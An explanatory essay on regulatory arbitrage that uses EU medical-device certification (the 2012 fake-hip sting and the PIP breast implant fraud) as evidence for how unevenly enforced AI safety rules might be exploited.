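# Regulatory arbitrage when AI safety rules are applied unevenly across jurisdictions

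## Regulatory arbitrage and how product certification works in Europe

Regulatory arbitrage means legally arranging an activity so that it falls under a more lenient rule or enforcer. The term comes from finance, where arbitrage means profiting from a price difference between two markets. A company does this when it registers in a low-tax country while its staff and customers stay where they are, or when it sends a product for approval to the most lenient inspector.

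Governments are writing AI safety rules at different speeds and with different strictness, while the largest developers sell the same systems almost everywhere. AI laws are too new to show whether developers will seek out lenient jurisdictions, or how much less safe the public would be if they did, but older fields offer evidence. Since the early 1990s, makers of medical devices in Europe have chosen which certifier judges them, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 reuses much of that procedure for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those in uses that the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or rights.

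### Definitions, and three choices a firm may have

Scholars disagree about how broadly to define regulatory arbitrage. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces the term to debates about offshore finance in the era of deregulation. Murray objects that some writers now apply it to any legal avoidance in any period, which encourages a fatalistic belief that all regulation is futile. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, collects the narrower definitions, including one by the law professor Victor Fleischer, for whom a firm engages in regulatory arbitrage when it exploits a gap between the economic substance of a deal and its regulatory treatment. Fleischer's example is a company that would be better governed as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, without changing its underlying business.

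Annelise Riles, another legal scholar whom Pollman discusses, separates jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between places, from categorical arbitrage, which exploits differences between legal labels in one place (Uber, for instance, classes its drivers as something other than employees). Riles counts differences in regulatory practice as well as differences in law. This matters for safety rules because two states may have identical rules but enforce them much more strictly in one than in the other.

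Forum shopping is the form of regulatory arbitrage in which a firm picks who will judge it. Depending on the law, a firm may be able to choose who certifies its product, which state's authority supervises it, and where it operates or sells.

A company that chooses its certifier is still assessed against the same rules, whereas choosing a supervising state usually means choosing a legal home. In 2018, shortly before the EU's data protection regulation took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that its American headquarters, rather than its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users outside Europe. This put their data under less strict US privacy law. AI developers may have a smaller version of this choice in regulatory sandboxes, where a national authority lets firms test systems under supervision. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025),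 some developers may drift towards the national sandboxes that look least strict.

Companies can choose where to operate separately from where to sell. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) uses the term "regulatory flight" for decisions not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. But a laboratory can move its researchers abroad and still sell to Europeans, and the move does not exempt it from rules that bind whoever sells in a market. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways to get around the EU AI Act, notes that some scholars see provisions of the Act as an attempt to close off this route.

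The danger to the public depends on how a firm responds to strict rules. If a firm withdraws from a strict country, people there lose the product's benefits but also avoid its hazards, whereas a firm that finds a lenient certifier keeps all its customers, including those in the strictest country. This makes European product certification a hard test of whether uneven enforcement matters.

### From legal requirement to market

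In *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the European Commission describes product safety as a chain in which one weak link endangers the rest. A product's quality depends on how well it is made and tested, testing depends on the bodies that do it, those bodies depend on the authorities that control them, and the whole system depends on checks after sale. The links are easiest to see by following one product, such as an artificial hip.

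The chain starts with essential requirements, which legislators write into the law for each type of product. These set the level of safety and performance that a hip implant must reach. The engineering detail is in harmonised standards, technical specifications that European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. If a manufacturer follows such a standard, its product is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but the manufacturer may also prove compliance another way.

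When the Commission proposed a reform in October 2026, it estimated that the average standard takes six years and that its changes would cut this to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Until a standard exists, certifiers have less guidance on how to interpret broadly worded requirements, which leaves them more room to differ.

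The next step is conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements before anyone sells it. Legislators choose the procedure according to risk. The lightest relies on the maker's own internal controls, and the heaviest combines an audit of the maker's quality system with an examination of the design. In 2012, medical device law let makers of sticking plasters certify themselves (European Commission, *Impact assessment on the revision of the regulatory framework for medical devices*, 2012). Hip replacements were in the top risk class, so their makers had to use a notified body.

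A notified body is a certifier, usually a private company paid by the maker, that a European state has authorized to do these assessments. It must show technical competence and independence from the maker, and it normally carries liability insurance. A public body in each state, the notifying authority, decides which certifiers to admit and takes full responsibility for their competence. It usually relies on accreditation, a technical examination by a national accreditation body whose European counterparts review its work. The Commission prefers accreditation, but it is optional. A state that skips it must send the Commission and the other states evidence that the certifier is competent. They then have two months to object, compared with two weeks for an accredited certifier.

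Certifiers could in principle shop for a lenient authority, just as makers shop for a lenient certifier, but the rules limit this. A certifier must apply for authorisation in the state where it has its legal seat, and the European Commission does not allow a head office with a few sales staff to hold the authorisation while the real assessment is done elsewhere.

Once the hip has passed, the maker signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. The hip can then be sold across the EU, and member states generally may not require a second approval. After that, protection depends on market surveillance, in which national authorities inspect products already on sale and can restrict or withdraw them. Authorities inspect few products. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that they checked 102 products per million inhabitants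 in 2024, up from 82 in 2023. Despite the increase, the Commission called market surveillance "insufficient" and the performance of national controls "uneven". France has asked for a surveillance authority at EU level, and the Commission has raised the idea as a possibility.

### Why one approval opens every market

The CE marking works because states accept it without repeating the assessment behind it. In 2012, a manufacturer with a certificate for a medical device could sell it in 32 countries: the 27 EU members at the time, four associated states and Turkey. The manufacturer did not have to be based in any of them, or use a certifier from the country where it wanted to sell.

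A single certifier's decision can stop new sales of a product across Europe. *Battling with the gatekeepers to the European market* (CMS, 2024) describes a dispute over a heart stent made by an Indian company, which the law firm CMS represented. Surgeons across Europe were using the stent in about 8,000 operations a month. In January 2024, after a competitor arranged complaints about the thickness of the stent's walls, the Norwegian notified body that had certified it suspended the certificate, and new sales stopped throughout the European market. A Norwegian court lifted the suspension for lack of proper reasons, and the Norwegian Medicines Authority later annulled it. The maker then began moving its products to another notified body, as the law allows. According to CMS, the ways a maker can challenge a certifier in court also vary from state to state, which gives makers another difference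 to consider when they choose a certifier.

This matters for safety because notified bodies were not equally careful. In its 2012 assessment, the European Commission reported that authorities and manufacturers saw significant differences in how states supervised notified bodies and in the quality and depth of the bodies' work. Notified bodies acknowledged these differences too. The Commission concluded that patients received an uneven level of protection. In one case, makers of a new type of catheter complained that a notified body had examined their competitor's devices too lightly, and after a long investigation the responsible state withdrew that body's authority over such devices. The complaint suggests that manufacturers can tell which notified bodies are weak, sometimes before the authorities can.

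### Two illustrations

Two small calculations, using invented pass rates, illustrate how much choice can add to uneven or imperfect checking.

The Commission counted 78 notified bodies for medical devices in August 2011. Suppose that 70 of them would pass a certain dangerous device 1% of the time and the other eight would pass it 50% of the time. A maker that picks a certifier at random succeeds with probability

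(70 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.50) ÷ 78 ≈ 0.06,

or about 6%. A maker that knows which eight are lax goes to one of them and succeeds 50% of the time. The certifiers are the same in both cases, and the maker's knowledge alone multiplies the risk by eight. Now suppose that regulators close seven of the eight lax bodies. The random maker's chance falls to 1.7%. The informed maker's chance stays at 50%, because one lax certifier is all it needs. An average across certifiers, or a count of how many are bad, therefore reveals little about the risk from makers who choose deliberately.

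In the other illustration, a dangerous device can win approval even though every certifier is strict. Suppose that fourteen certifiers each independently reject the device 90% of the time. (Fourteen is the number of certifiers to which undercover investigators offered a fake hip implant in 2012.) A maker that applies once succeeds 10% of the time. If it keeps applying until one accepts, the probability that all fourteen refuse is 0.9^14, or about 0.23, so it succeeds 77% of the time. Its chance of success exceeds 50% by the seventh application.

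These results depend on their assumptions. The 77% assumes that certifiers' verdicts are independent. Certifiers who read the same file may well notice the same flaw, and if their verdicts always agreed, fourteen applications would succeed no more often than one, 10% of the time. The true figure should lie somewhere between. However, a refusal can show a maker which weakness to hide next time, which pushes the figure up. The 77% also assumes that refusals stay hidden and that the maker can afford the fees and tolerate the delay. The 50% assumes that the maker knows which certifiers are lax. Both figures are the chance that a dangerous device gets through if somebody submits it, and they don't measure how many makers would try.

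Now suppose that makers must disclose earlier refusals. A certifier that knows of a refusal can ask for the reasons and examine the problem closely. If the chance of passing dropped from 10% to 1% after the first refusal, fourteen applications would succeed about 21% of the time instead of 77%. If no certifier approved a product after its first refusal, the figure would be 10%. However, disclosure does not stop a maker from going straight to a lax certifier, since that maker may have no refusal to report. To prevent this, regulators have to find the weakest certifiers and either raise their standards or remove all of them.

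### Race to the bottom or Brussels effect

People disagree about how rules change once firms can choose between jurisdictions or certifiers. The pessimistic theory predicts a race to the bottom. Notified bodies are paid by the makers they assess, and a maker refused by one can go to another, so a strict body loses business. Governments face a milder form of the same pressure because headquarters and laboratories bring jobs and tax revenue. When one government relaxes its rules, others have a reason to follow.

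The market does not correct this by itself. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, points out that ordinary financial arbitrage closes the price gap it exploits, because traders buy on the cheaper side until the prices converge. Regulatory arbitrage does not close the legal gap, so the lenient option stays attractive for as long as the gap lasts. Harm can occur without a race to the bottom. In the first illustration, 70 certifiers keep their standards unchanged throughout, and the informed maker still gets its device approved half the time.

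The opposite theory is the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. A company that wants to sell in a large, strict market must meet that market's rules there, and making one version for the whole world is often cheaper than maintaining two. Companies may also do this to protect their reputations, since customers elsewhere may ask why they are getting the less safe product.

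Much of the disagreement between the two theories goes away once their different legal conditions are clear. The Brussels effect needs a market that decides for itself what may enter, while a race to the bottom is most likely where one jurisdiction must accept another's approval. Inside the European certification system, every certifier already applies the same rule and every certificate gives the same right to sell, so, reputation aside, the Brussels effect has almost no scope there. It has much more between Europe and the rest of the world. The cost of making two versions also matters. A second production line is expensive, but an online service can switch off a feature for one country (geoblocking) fairly cheaply, which gives its developer less reason to offer everyone the strictest version.

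Pollman asks why firms do not engage in more regulatory arbitrage, given how much laws differ between countries, and finds two constraints. First, public disapproval can make a lenient arrangement less attractive than it seemed. Second, a company that moves for the sake of one rule becomes subject to the new country's other laws too, and must consider investors, skilled staff and its executives' own wishes. Both constraints apply most strongly to relocation. A manufacturer that changes certifier signs a new contract and keeps its factory, staff and investors. Public disapproval is also less likely, because few patients will ever learn which notified body approved their hip implant.

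The threat of relocation can also loosen rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the industry's case against regulation, quotes OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. A government that believes such warnings may relax its rules even if no firm has left or would have left, which is the same outcome that the race-to-the-bottom theory predicts.

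### The case for some variation

The usual remedy for arbitrage is harmonisation, which means making rules, or the way authorities enforce them, the same across jurisdictions. But a mistake in a uniform rule applies everywhere, and regulators have no other rule in force to compare it with. Nabilou (2017), writing about hedge funds, calls harmonisation and similar cures for arbitrage "at best misguided and at worst systemic risk amplifiers". Hedge funds can all fail together in a way that hip implants cannot, but the point about shared mistakes applies to both. Pollman also cites the argument that arbitrage sometimes shows legislators that they are treating similar businesses differently for no good reason.

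Variation can also get useful devices to patients sooner, because a state or certifier can act before a common standard is ready, and one that takes six years delays good products along with bad ones. The second illustration also works in reverse. If certifiers wrongly refuse a safe device 30% of the time, a maker with one attempt gets it to patients 70% of the time, and a maker with two attempts 91%. Any rule that penalizes second applications will therefore punish some honest makers, and the stent case shows that certifiers are sometimes too strict.

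Ashton records that two European industry federations, BusinessEurope and Orgalim, support an EU market surveillance authority but do not want it to take over all the work of national authorities, because they think those authorities know their own markets better.

These arguments are strongest where the people who live under a rule also bear its results. A state that tries a lighter rule at home can watch what happens and change course. Under the CE marking system, a lax certifier in one country exposes patients in all the others to risk, and their governments have little say over who supervises it. Uneven oversight of a rule that everyone has already agreed on is also of little use as an experiment, because nobody planned it and, with so few inspections after sale, hardly anyone is measuring the outcome.

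## A fake hip implant offered to 14 certifiers in 2012

In 2012 reporters from the British medical journal *BMJ* and newspaper *The Daily Telegraph* posed as a company seeking approval for a dangerous hip implant they had invented. They named it the Changi TMH (for "Total Metal Hip") and offered it to 14 of the 78 notified bodies that then certified medical devices for the European market.

They modelled the Changi on a real implant. In a metal-on-metal hip, the ball and socket are both metal and can shed cobalt and chromium ions into the blood as they rub together. Doctors feared that these ions damaged muscle, bone and nerves. The manufacturer DePuy recalled two such hips worldwide in August 2010, after a register of joint replacements in England and Wales showed that many patients had needed a second operation, according to UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* (2012). By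 2012, any certifier of hips had reason to know about the recall.

The reporters also disclosed the defect. They wrote in the dossier that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), which reprints the journal's announcement. A certifier could therefore have found the fault by reading and understanding the file, without a laboratory.

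Fiona Godlee, the BMJ's editor, defended the deception in *Undercover action* (2012), arguing that the public interest was pressing and that the journal could not have got the information any other way. The BMJ's ethics committee approved the plan. The journal had used similar methods before, sending hundreds of peer reviewers a fake paper with planted errors for a trial published in 1998.

### What the certifiers and their agents offered

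The reporters said they represented a Chinese manufacturer and asked 14 notified bodies in five countries for quotes. Prices ranged from €2,750 to €50,000, plus charges for annual checks. The bodies also competed on speed and on how likely they said an application was to succeed. Only a few said they would insist on a clinical study of the hip in patients, and many could not say what form such a study should take.

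An official of ITC, a notified body in the Czech Republic, told the reporters that ITC was on the side of the manufacturer, "not on the side of patients". When the journalists later asked ITC about this, it replied that it acted "in full accordance with the law". An employee of a Turkish notified body called certification a "money making business" in which bodies lowered their standards to attract more work. A Hungarian notified body said that clients rarely "if ever" failed. EVPU, a Slovak body, offered to "cross the line" and advise on the application it would be assessing. European rules forbade this because a certifier that helps to write a file is then assessing its own work.

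Several bodies also advised on how to disguise the hip's origin. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* summarises the allegations and the replies. An SGS executive in Budapest allegedly explained how a company in Hungary could front for the Chinese maker, so that patients would think they were getting a European product. SGS replied that discussing "own-brand labelling" was a proper part of understanding a client's needs, and that its technical review would have caught the problem with an all-metal hip and SGS would have refused the CE marking. EVPU declined to comment.

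ITC and a second Slovak body, 3eC, told the reporters that they had representatives in Asia who handled applications from there. In *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (2012), Deborah Cohen, the BMJ's investigations editor, describes a meeting in Seoul with ITC's Korean partner, whose president said it had more than 1,000 clients. According to the Daily Telegraph's *faulty medical implants investigation* (2012), the Korean office asked $17,000 for certification, four times what the Czech office had suggested, plus $12,000 for consultancy from a sister company. The president described the two firms as separate and independent, but an employee who drove the reporters back to their hotel said that "the working people are the same".

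Before the meeting, the Korean office's general manager told a reporter that the office had never had an application rejected. When reporters asked 3eC's agent in Hong Kong how many of his clients won approval, he laughed and said 100%. The employee in Seoul said the European system was easier than the American one because manufacturers paid the notified bodies, which therefore wanted applications to succeed. ITC Korea later called the meeting "simply a private talk" that might have included some exaggeration.

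A near-perfect success rate doesn't prove that a certifier is lax. Even a strict certifier could refuse almost nobody outright, because a certifier that finds a gap in a file usually tells the maker, which fills the gap and resubmits. The Hong Kong agent described a similar process, in which he checked each file and told the client what was missing before it went to Slovakia. But this help makes patients safer only if the maker fixes the device, and more paperwork could not have fixed the Changi's fault.

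### How far the approval went

No notified body issued a certificate for the Changi. The reporters filed a complete application, with payment, at only one, in Slovakia. Godlee writes that this body was happy with the design and confirmed it would approve the hip, subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. The test had to end there because there was no factory. The remaining checks would have covered whether the maker could produce the hip as designed, but a hip made as designed would have released toxic ions, as the dossier described.

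Press accounts sometimes went further. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, a summary of the newspaper's story, states that bodies in both Slovakia and the Czech Republic granted provisional approval, and that the Czech body's fee depended on whether the application passed. Such a fee would give the certifier a financial incentive to approve applications. But the evidence for the Czech approval appears to be what staff told prospective clients in meetings, which is weaker than the Slovak body's verdict on a dossier it had been paid to review.

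Only four of the 14 bodies raised concerns about the implant, according to Mesh Medical Device News Desk, a news site that covers device failures. The other ten would not necessarily have certified it. Most of them were answering a request for a price, often through sales staff, and, as SGS said, a company that quotes a price may still reject the file when its engineers review it.

The Hungarian government made the same point after an inquiry by the national health authority. In *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*, the Ministry of Human Resources announced that the country's notified bodies had issued no certificate, signed no contract and made no offer, because they had too little data about the device. It added that they had known about the risks and had given the visitors information as the law required. This fairly answers the charge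 that they approved a toxic hip, but not the complaint that somebody in Budapest coached a client on relabelling. The state was also judging certifiers that it had itself authorised.

Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, was less defensive. In *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article*, it accepted that the story showed three bodies with practices that might raise serious questions about patient safety. It also pointed out that the number of notified bodies had almost doubled since the system began, as new states joined. Team-NB made its voluntary code of conduct compulsory for members, but its 2012 figures cover only 28 bodies, so the code probably bound well under half of the 78.

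### What officials already knew

European officials had described the same weakness a month before the story broke. The European Commission's impact assessment of September 2012 recorded differences between notified bodies, especially in how they judged a maker's clinical evidence and whether they used existing powers such as unannounced factory inspections and product checks.

The Commission traced the problem to the way states controlled the certifiers, known as notified bodies. The directives set minimum requirements for these bodies, but the requirements were "very vague". National authorities had written a shared handbook on choosing and supervising certifiers, but each authority was free to ignore it, and nothing ensured that they applied common criteria. Because 24 EU and associated states, Turkey and Australia all authorised certifiers, one state could accept a body that another would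 have rejected. The Commission still did not think the system was fundamentally unsound.

Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), took a similar view in the spring of 2012. In *Regulation of medical implants*, its evidence to a parliamentary committee, the agency reported "general concern" about how much the performance of notified bodies varied, but still opposed fundamental change. It estimated that the EU market held more than 400,000 different devices, and argued that private certifiers, unlike a public office, could specialise and hire staff as demand grew.

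The directives also left decisions on clinical data to the notified body's discretion, as the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine at Oxford and the BMJ told the same committee in *Medical Implants* (2012). A maker could run a trial of its own implant or rely on published data about a similar one, which regulators call equivalence. One body might accept a hip with a slightly different alloy or a larger ball based on an older model's record, while another asked for data from new patients over two more years, and both could claim to be applying the directive.

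Some of these differences existed within a single country. A reader who responded to the BMJ's main article, *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (2012), noted that Germany alone had 16 notified bodies. Three had TÜV in their names and looked to outsiders like branches of one firm, but they were separate, competing companies with quite different internal policies for judging clinical data. A manufacturer could look for a more accommodating certifier without leaving Germany, and tighter supervision of one state by another would not have changed that.

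### How much is known about why makers choose

The evidence so far is about what certifiers offered. There is much less evidence that makers chose a certifier or a state because it was lenient, and nearly all of it is second-hand.

The most direct claim came a week after the sting, when the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee warned that manufacturers were seeking approval in the member states with the least stringent regimes. According to *MPs slam medical body over hip implant scandal*, a report by Britain's mechanical engineering institution, IMechE, the committee said that some manufacturers rejected by one body had gone to another and passed. The committee's chair, Andrew Miller, was more cautious when the Commons debated the committee's report in March 2013. He said that manufacturers can exploit differences between bodies but that "we simply do not know how widespread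 the problem is", according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Wednesday 6th March 2013* (2013).

Miller also explained that when one notified body turned a device down and another accepted it, the refusal stayed secret because it counted as commercially confidential. The committee wanted a public record of every approach a manufacturer made to a notified body. Building Better Healthcare's *Undercover probe reveals continuing failures in medical device regulations* (2012) reported that it was also impossible to find out which body had licensed a particular device. The Royal College of Surgeons and the British Orthopaedic Association called for a compulsory database that would at least show which implants had a licence and on what basis. Without knowing which body had certified each device, outside researchers could not check whether some certifiers' devices failed more often than others'.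 No published study appears to have made this comparison for the period.

The catheter case in the Commission's assessment is closer to an actual event, because a real device went through a certifier that could not show the necessary competence. But the maker may have chosen that certifier for its price or location, without knowing how weak it was.

The number of certificates a certifier withdraws is a poor measure of its strictness, although a strict certifier should cancel more certificates when it finds problems. Clinica, a trade publication for the device industry, reported in *Certificate withdrawals* that notified bodies in the United Kingdom and Ireland had the highest average number of withdrawals in Europe, and suggested that they might be the strictest. But an average per body depends on how many clients each body has. If one body withdraws 20 of its 2,000 certificates and another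 withdraws three of its 68, the first has far more withdrawals, but the second has cancelled a larger share of its certificates (4.4% against 1%). Bodies with careless clients would also withdraw certificates more often than equally strict bodies with careful clients.

Withdrawal counts are also hard to interpret because some certificates lapse for reasons unrelated to the certifier. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2023* (2024) counted 337 withdrawn certificates that year, an average of 12 per body, but one of the listed reasons was that the old directives had ended.

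Recent data partly show which certifiers manufacturers choose. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) covers 41 certifiers, which held an average of 347 certificates each under the current regulations at the end of 2025, with a median of 68. Two had issued more than 1,000 each, and 33 had issued fewer than 300. This concentration could arise because manufacturers seek out lenient certifiers or because they prefer large, well-known ones with many specialists. Distinguishing these explanations would require an independent measure of each certifier's strictness, which Team-NB's counts do not provide. The counts also describe the market after a decade of reform, with fewer certifiers than in 2012.

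Advice to manufacturers gives some idea of what they care about. *How to Choose a Notified Body for Medical Devices and IVDs* (Moreira and Martins, 2026), a consultancy's guide, tells manufacturers to check first whether a notified body has the authority to assess their type of product, then to consider its expertise, capacity and communication. Price and reputation come later. The guide doesn't list leniency as a criterion, but a consultancy would be unlikely to recommend it in print.

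Eidel (2022) is blunter in *The Great Notified Body Survey*, written for firms that make medical software. Eidel says that a company with a pragmatic auditor who understands technology will ship regular updates and do well, while a "nit-picky" and technically incompetent auditor will bring progress to a halt. This may partly reflect a preference for soft treatment. But an auditor who doesn't understand software can demand pages of pointless documentation and still miss a dangerous bug, so avoiding that auditor may not make the product any less safe. Strictness and incompetence can feel much the same to makers, which is one reason a survey of their preferences cannot show how many of them shop for leniency.

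### What can be inferred from the fake hip

The investigation shows that in 2012 a maker with an openly dangerous implant could find a certifier willing to accept its design, and that certifiers competed for such customers, some by advertising easy approval. It does not show how many makers accepted such offers.

The sample cannot show what share of certifiers were lax. The reporters approached 14 of 78 bodies, and most of those they quoted were in central and eastern Europe or Turkey. If the reporters chose bodies they expected to be lax, the results overstate how common the problem was. Miller told the Commons that the committee had heard no criticism of the British bodies. Only one body assessed a full application, so there was only one serious trial.

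That objection matters less for arbitrage than it would for a survey, because companies shopping for a certifier don't pick at random. The reporters collected quotations, listened to the sales talk and applied to a body that seemed likely to say yes, as an unscrupulous maker would. This took them several months as outsiders to the industry. A company with a regulatory department and a few contacts could presumably do it faster, so it is realistic to assume that some makers know which certifiers are lax.

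The standard for metal hips may also have been low everywhere, and the reporters might eventually have succeeded with a respectable certifier too. The DePuy hips that inspired the Changi had themselves needed a notified body's approval before surgeons in Europe could use them. If the standard was that low, the fault would lie more with the rule than with manufacturers' freedom to choose who enforced it. Four bodies did raise concerns, which suggests that standards varied somewhat, but four reactions at the quotation stage are weak evidence.

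Manufacturers also have ordinary reasons for choosing one certifier over another, such as a quick decision, a fair price, staff who speak their language and experts who know their product. The Korean office charged four times the Czech price. An Asian manufacturer might have paid that for help in its own language and time zone, or for a firm that had never seen an application rejected, and the receipts would not show which.

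In practice these motives are hard to separate from a wish for leniency, because careful work takes time. If an assessor costs €1,000 a day (an invented rate), a €2,750 fee pays for less than three days of work and a €50,000 fee pays for fifty. The quotations may have covered different services, so the real gap in effort was probably smaller. Still, a maker that chooses the cheapest and fastest body may get a shallow examination without meaning to, and the risk to its patients is the same as if it had wanted one.

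Shopping for lax certifiers would still be a concern even if nearly all manufacturers chose theirs for honest reasons. The MHRA estimated that more than 1,000 new devices in the highest risk class reached the EU market each year. If one manufacturer in a hundred shopped for a lax certifier, that would be about ten devices a year. The manufacturers with the most reason to do so are those whose files would fail a strict review. A survey would probably miss them, because few companies would admit to it.

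The Changi's imaginary maker knew from its own tests that the hip was toxic, but many dangerous devices come with no such evidence. A company that sincerely believes in its product has no motive to avoid a strict certifier, though it may still happen to hire one that overlooks the same problems it did. That risk exists whenever certifiers differ, with or without arbitrage. The BioMed Alliance (2025), which represents European medical societies, warned that there was still no guarantee of predictable results when different notified bodies reviewed devices of the same type or class.

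## The PIP breast implants: a French maker and a German certifier

From 2002 until French authorities stopped it in 2010, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. Certificates from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, allowed the implants to carry the CE marking. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants, according to FDAnews.

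Court records from France and Germany give only weak support for reading the case as forum shopping, even though a French firm had gone to a German certifier. The records do show, in unusual detail, how the certifier could visit the factory eight times and miss the fraud.

### From certificate to withdrawal

*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, gives the fullest chronology. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. Auditors from TÜV's French sister company carried out or took part in the audit visits.

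PIP had trouble with regulators before the gel fraud began. In May 2000 the American authorities refused to let it sell implants in the United States. *Neither protective nor harmonized* (Jarman, Rozenblum and Huang, 2020) lists a warning letter that the US Food and Drug Administration sent the company on 22 June 2000. PIP's silicone implants were suspended in December 2000, but the suspension ended four months later after the company supplied documents. The American letter came more than two years before the change of gel, so it cannot have been about the fraud, though it might have led a certifier to look harder at the firm. TÜV later argued in court that nobody had told it of the American refusal.

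The file that TÜV approved listed a gel made by NuSil. Criminal investigators dated PIP's first use of its own unapproved gel to October 2002, the month of TÜV's first renewal. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class, so a notified body now had to examine their design as well. PIP submitted its design on 25 February 2004 and received a certificate 19 days later.

French inspectors visited the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants were not filled with NuSil gel. PIP went into liquidation on 30 March, and TÜV suspended and then withdrew its certificates. Health authorities in France and elsewhere advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation.

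Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros in breast implant* (2024) reports that about a million implants were sold and that 400,000 women suffered damage to their health. The second figure is probably a misreading, since FDAnews gives 400,000 as the total number of women who received PIP implants.

A court in Marseille convicted PIP's managers of fraud in December 2013 and sentenced the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. The convictions became final in 2018, and Mas died in 2019. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that the criminal courts counted the certifier among the victims of the fraud.

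### What TÜV had to check and what it missed

PIP used full quality assurance, a procedure in which the notified body audits the maker's quality system and design file, then returns periodically to check that the maker is following the approved system. The notified body does not have to test a finished implant, and TÜV never tested one of PIP's. European law allowed notified bodies to arrive unannounced, run tests and demand any information they needed, but did not require them to do any of this routinely.

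TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). Before each audit, PIP switched production back to the approved gel and hid every trace of the industrial silicone, according to *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) from the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court. Eight audits were therefore hardly better than one, because the auditors always saw a factory that PIP had prepared for them. PIP did the same before inspections by the French authorities, so public inspectors missed the fraud too.

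The concealment was incomplete. French judges found that PIP's staff deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the company's purchasing database but left the NuSil entries in place. Those entries fell sharply from 2002, and there were none for 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years together.

The auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, and they had reviewed the purchasing department on visits from November 2004 onwards. TÜV replied that the comparison was harder than it sounds because PIP bought many materials for several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, match them to one product, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. These difficulties could excuse missing a modest shortfall, but they don't explain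 well how the auditors missed a year without any purchases.

The judges held that the missing purchases justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because staff hid the gel only when they knew auditors were coming. Asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would also have exposed it.

### Warnings that few countries shared

France was responsible for supervising PIP's factory, Germany for supervising its certifier, and every state for supervising the implants sold on its own market. British authorities had told the German authorities about ruptures, according to findings that TÜV disputed in the French case. TÜV argued that the rules did not provide for it to receive incident reports. It also said that PIP's reported rupture rate in France had stayed near 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other makers' rates, and had risen only at the end of 2009.

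National authorities were supposed to warn one another about dangerous devices, and the European Commission counted 748 such reports in 2010. Germany sent about 40% of them, the UK about 20% and Ireland about 15%. The other countries together sent about 190, and some sent none.

The number of incidents in each country does not explain these shares. Germany recorded about 6,000 incidents a year and sent roughly one warning for every 20, while the UK recorded about 10,000 and sent one for every 67. France also recorded about 10,000, but its warnings were counted only as part of the 190.

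These ratios are rough, because each country counted incidents differently and most incidents needed no action (about 76% in Germany and 65% in the UK). Guidelines from 2009 also did not require an authority to share a case if it thought the maker's correction was not essential for safety. A small state with few manufacturers may have had little to report.

Countries also responded differently to the same warning. After an incident with an insulin pump, one state ordered a recall, while others only required the maker to give doctors more information. The 2010 figures cover all medical devices in the year PIP collapsed, so they don't show whether a missing report delayed the discovery of the problem with its implants. But they make it plausible that a rupture problem could have been known in one country and not in another.

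### Who paid the women

PIP was bankrupt, and its insurance covered only harm in French territory. Neumann's *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz* explains that the EU's Court of Justice accepted this limit in June 2020. In a separate French case, an appeal court ordered the insurer to compensate women who had received their implants in France or Monaco but rejected two claims over surgery in Italy and Canada, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. For everyone else, TÜV was the obvious party to sue, since European law required notified bodies to carry liability insurance.

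Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the certifier's duties had been. It answered in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. A notified body does have "a duty to be alert", and once there is evidence that a device may break the rules, it must take all the steps necessary. The court also held that certification exists to protect patients, but it left national law to decide when a careless certifier must compensate them.

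The Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Schmitt's appeal that June (*Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie*, 2017). Three years later the same court was more favourable to claimants, in a case where a health insurer sought €50,287 for operations on 26 women. It held that patients could not rely on the contract between PIP and TÜV but could in principle sue a certifier for breaking a law meant to protect them.

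The 2020 ruling went against TÜV Rheinland on the law but made no practical difference. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) announced that the last German claim had failed, after more than 240 rulings in the company's favour, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also dismissed claims. The company describes the German courts as unanimous and does not mention the 2020 ruling.

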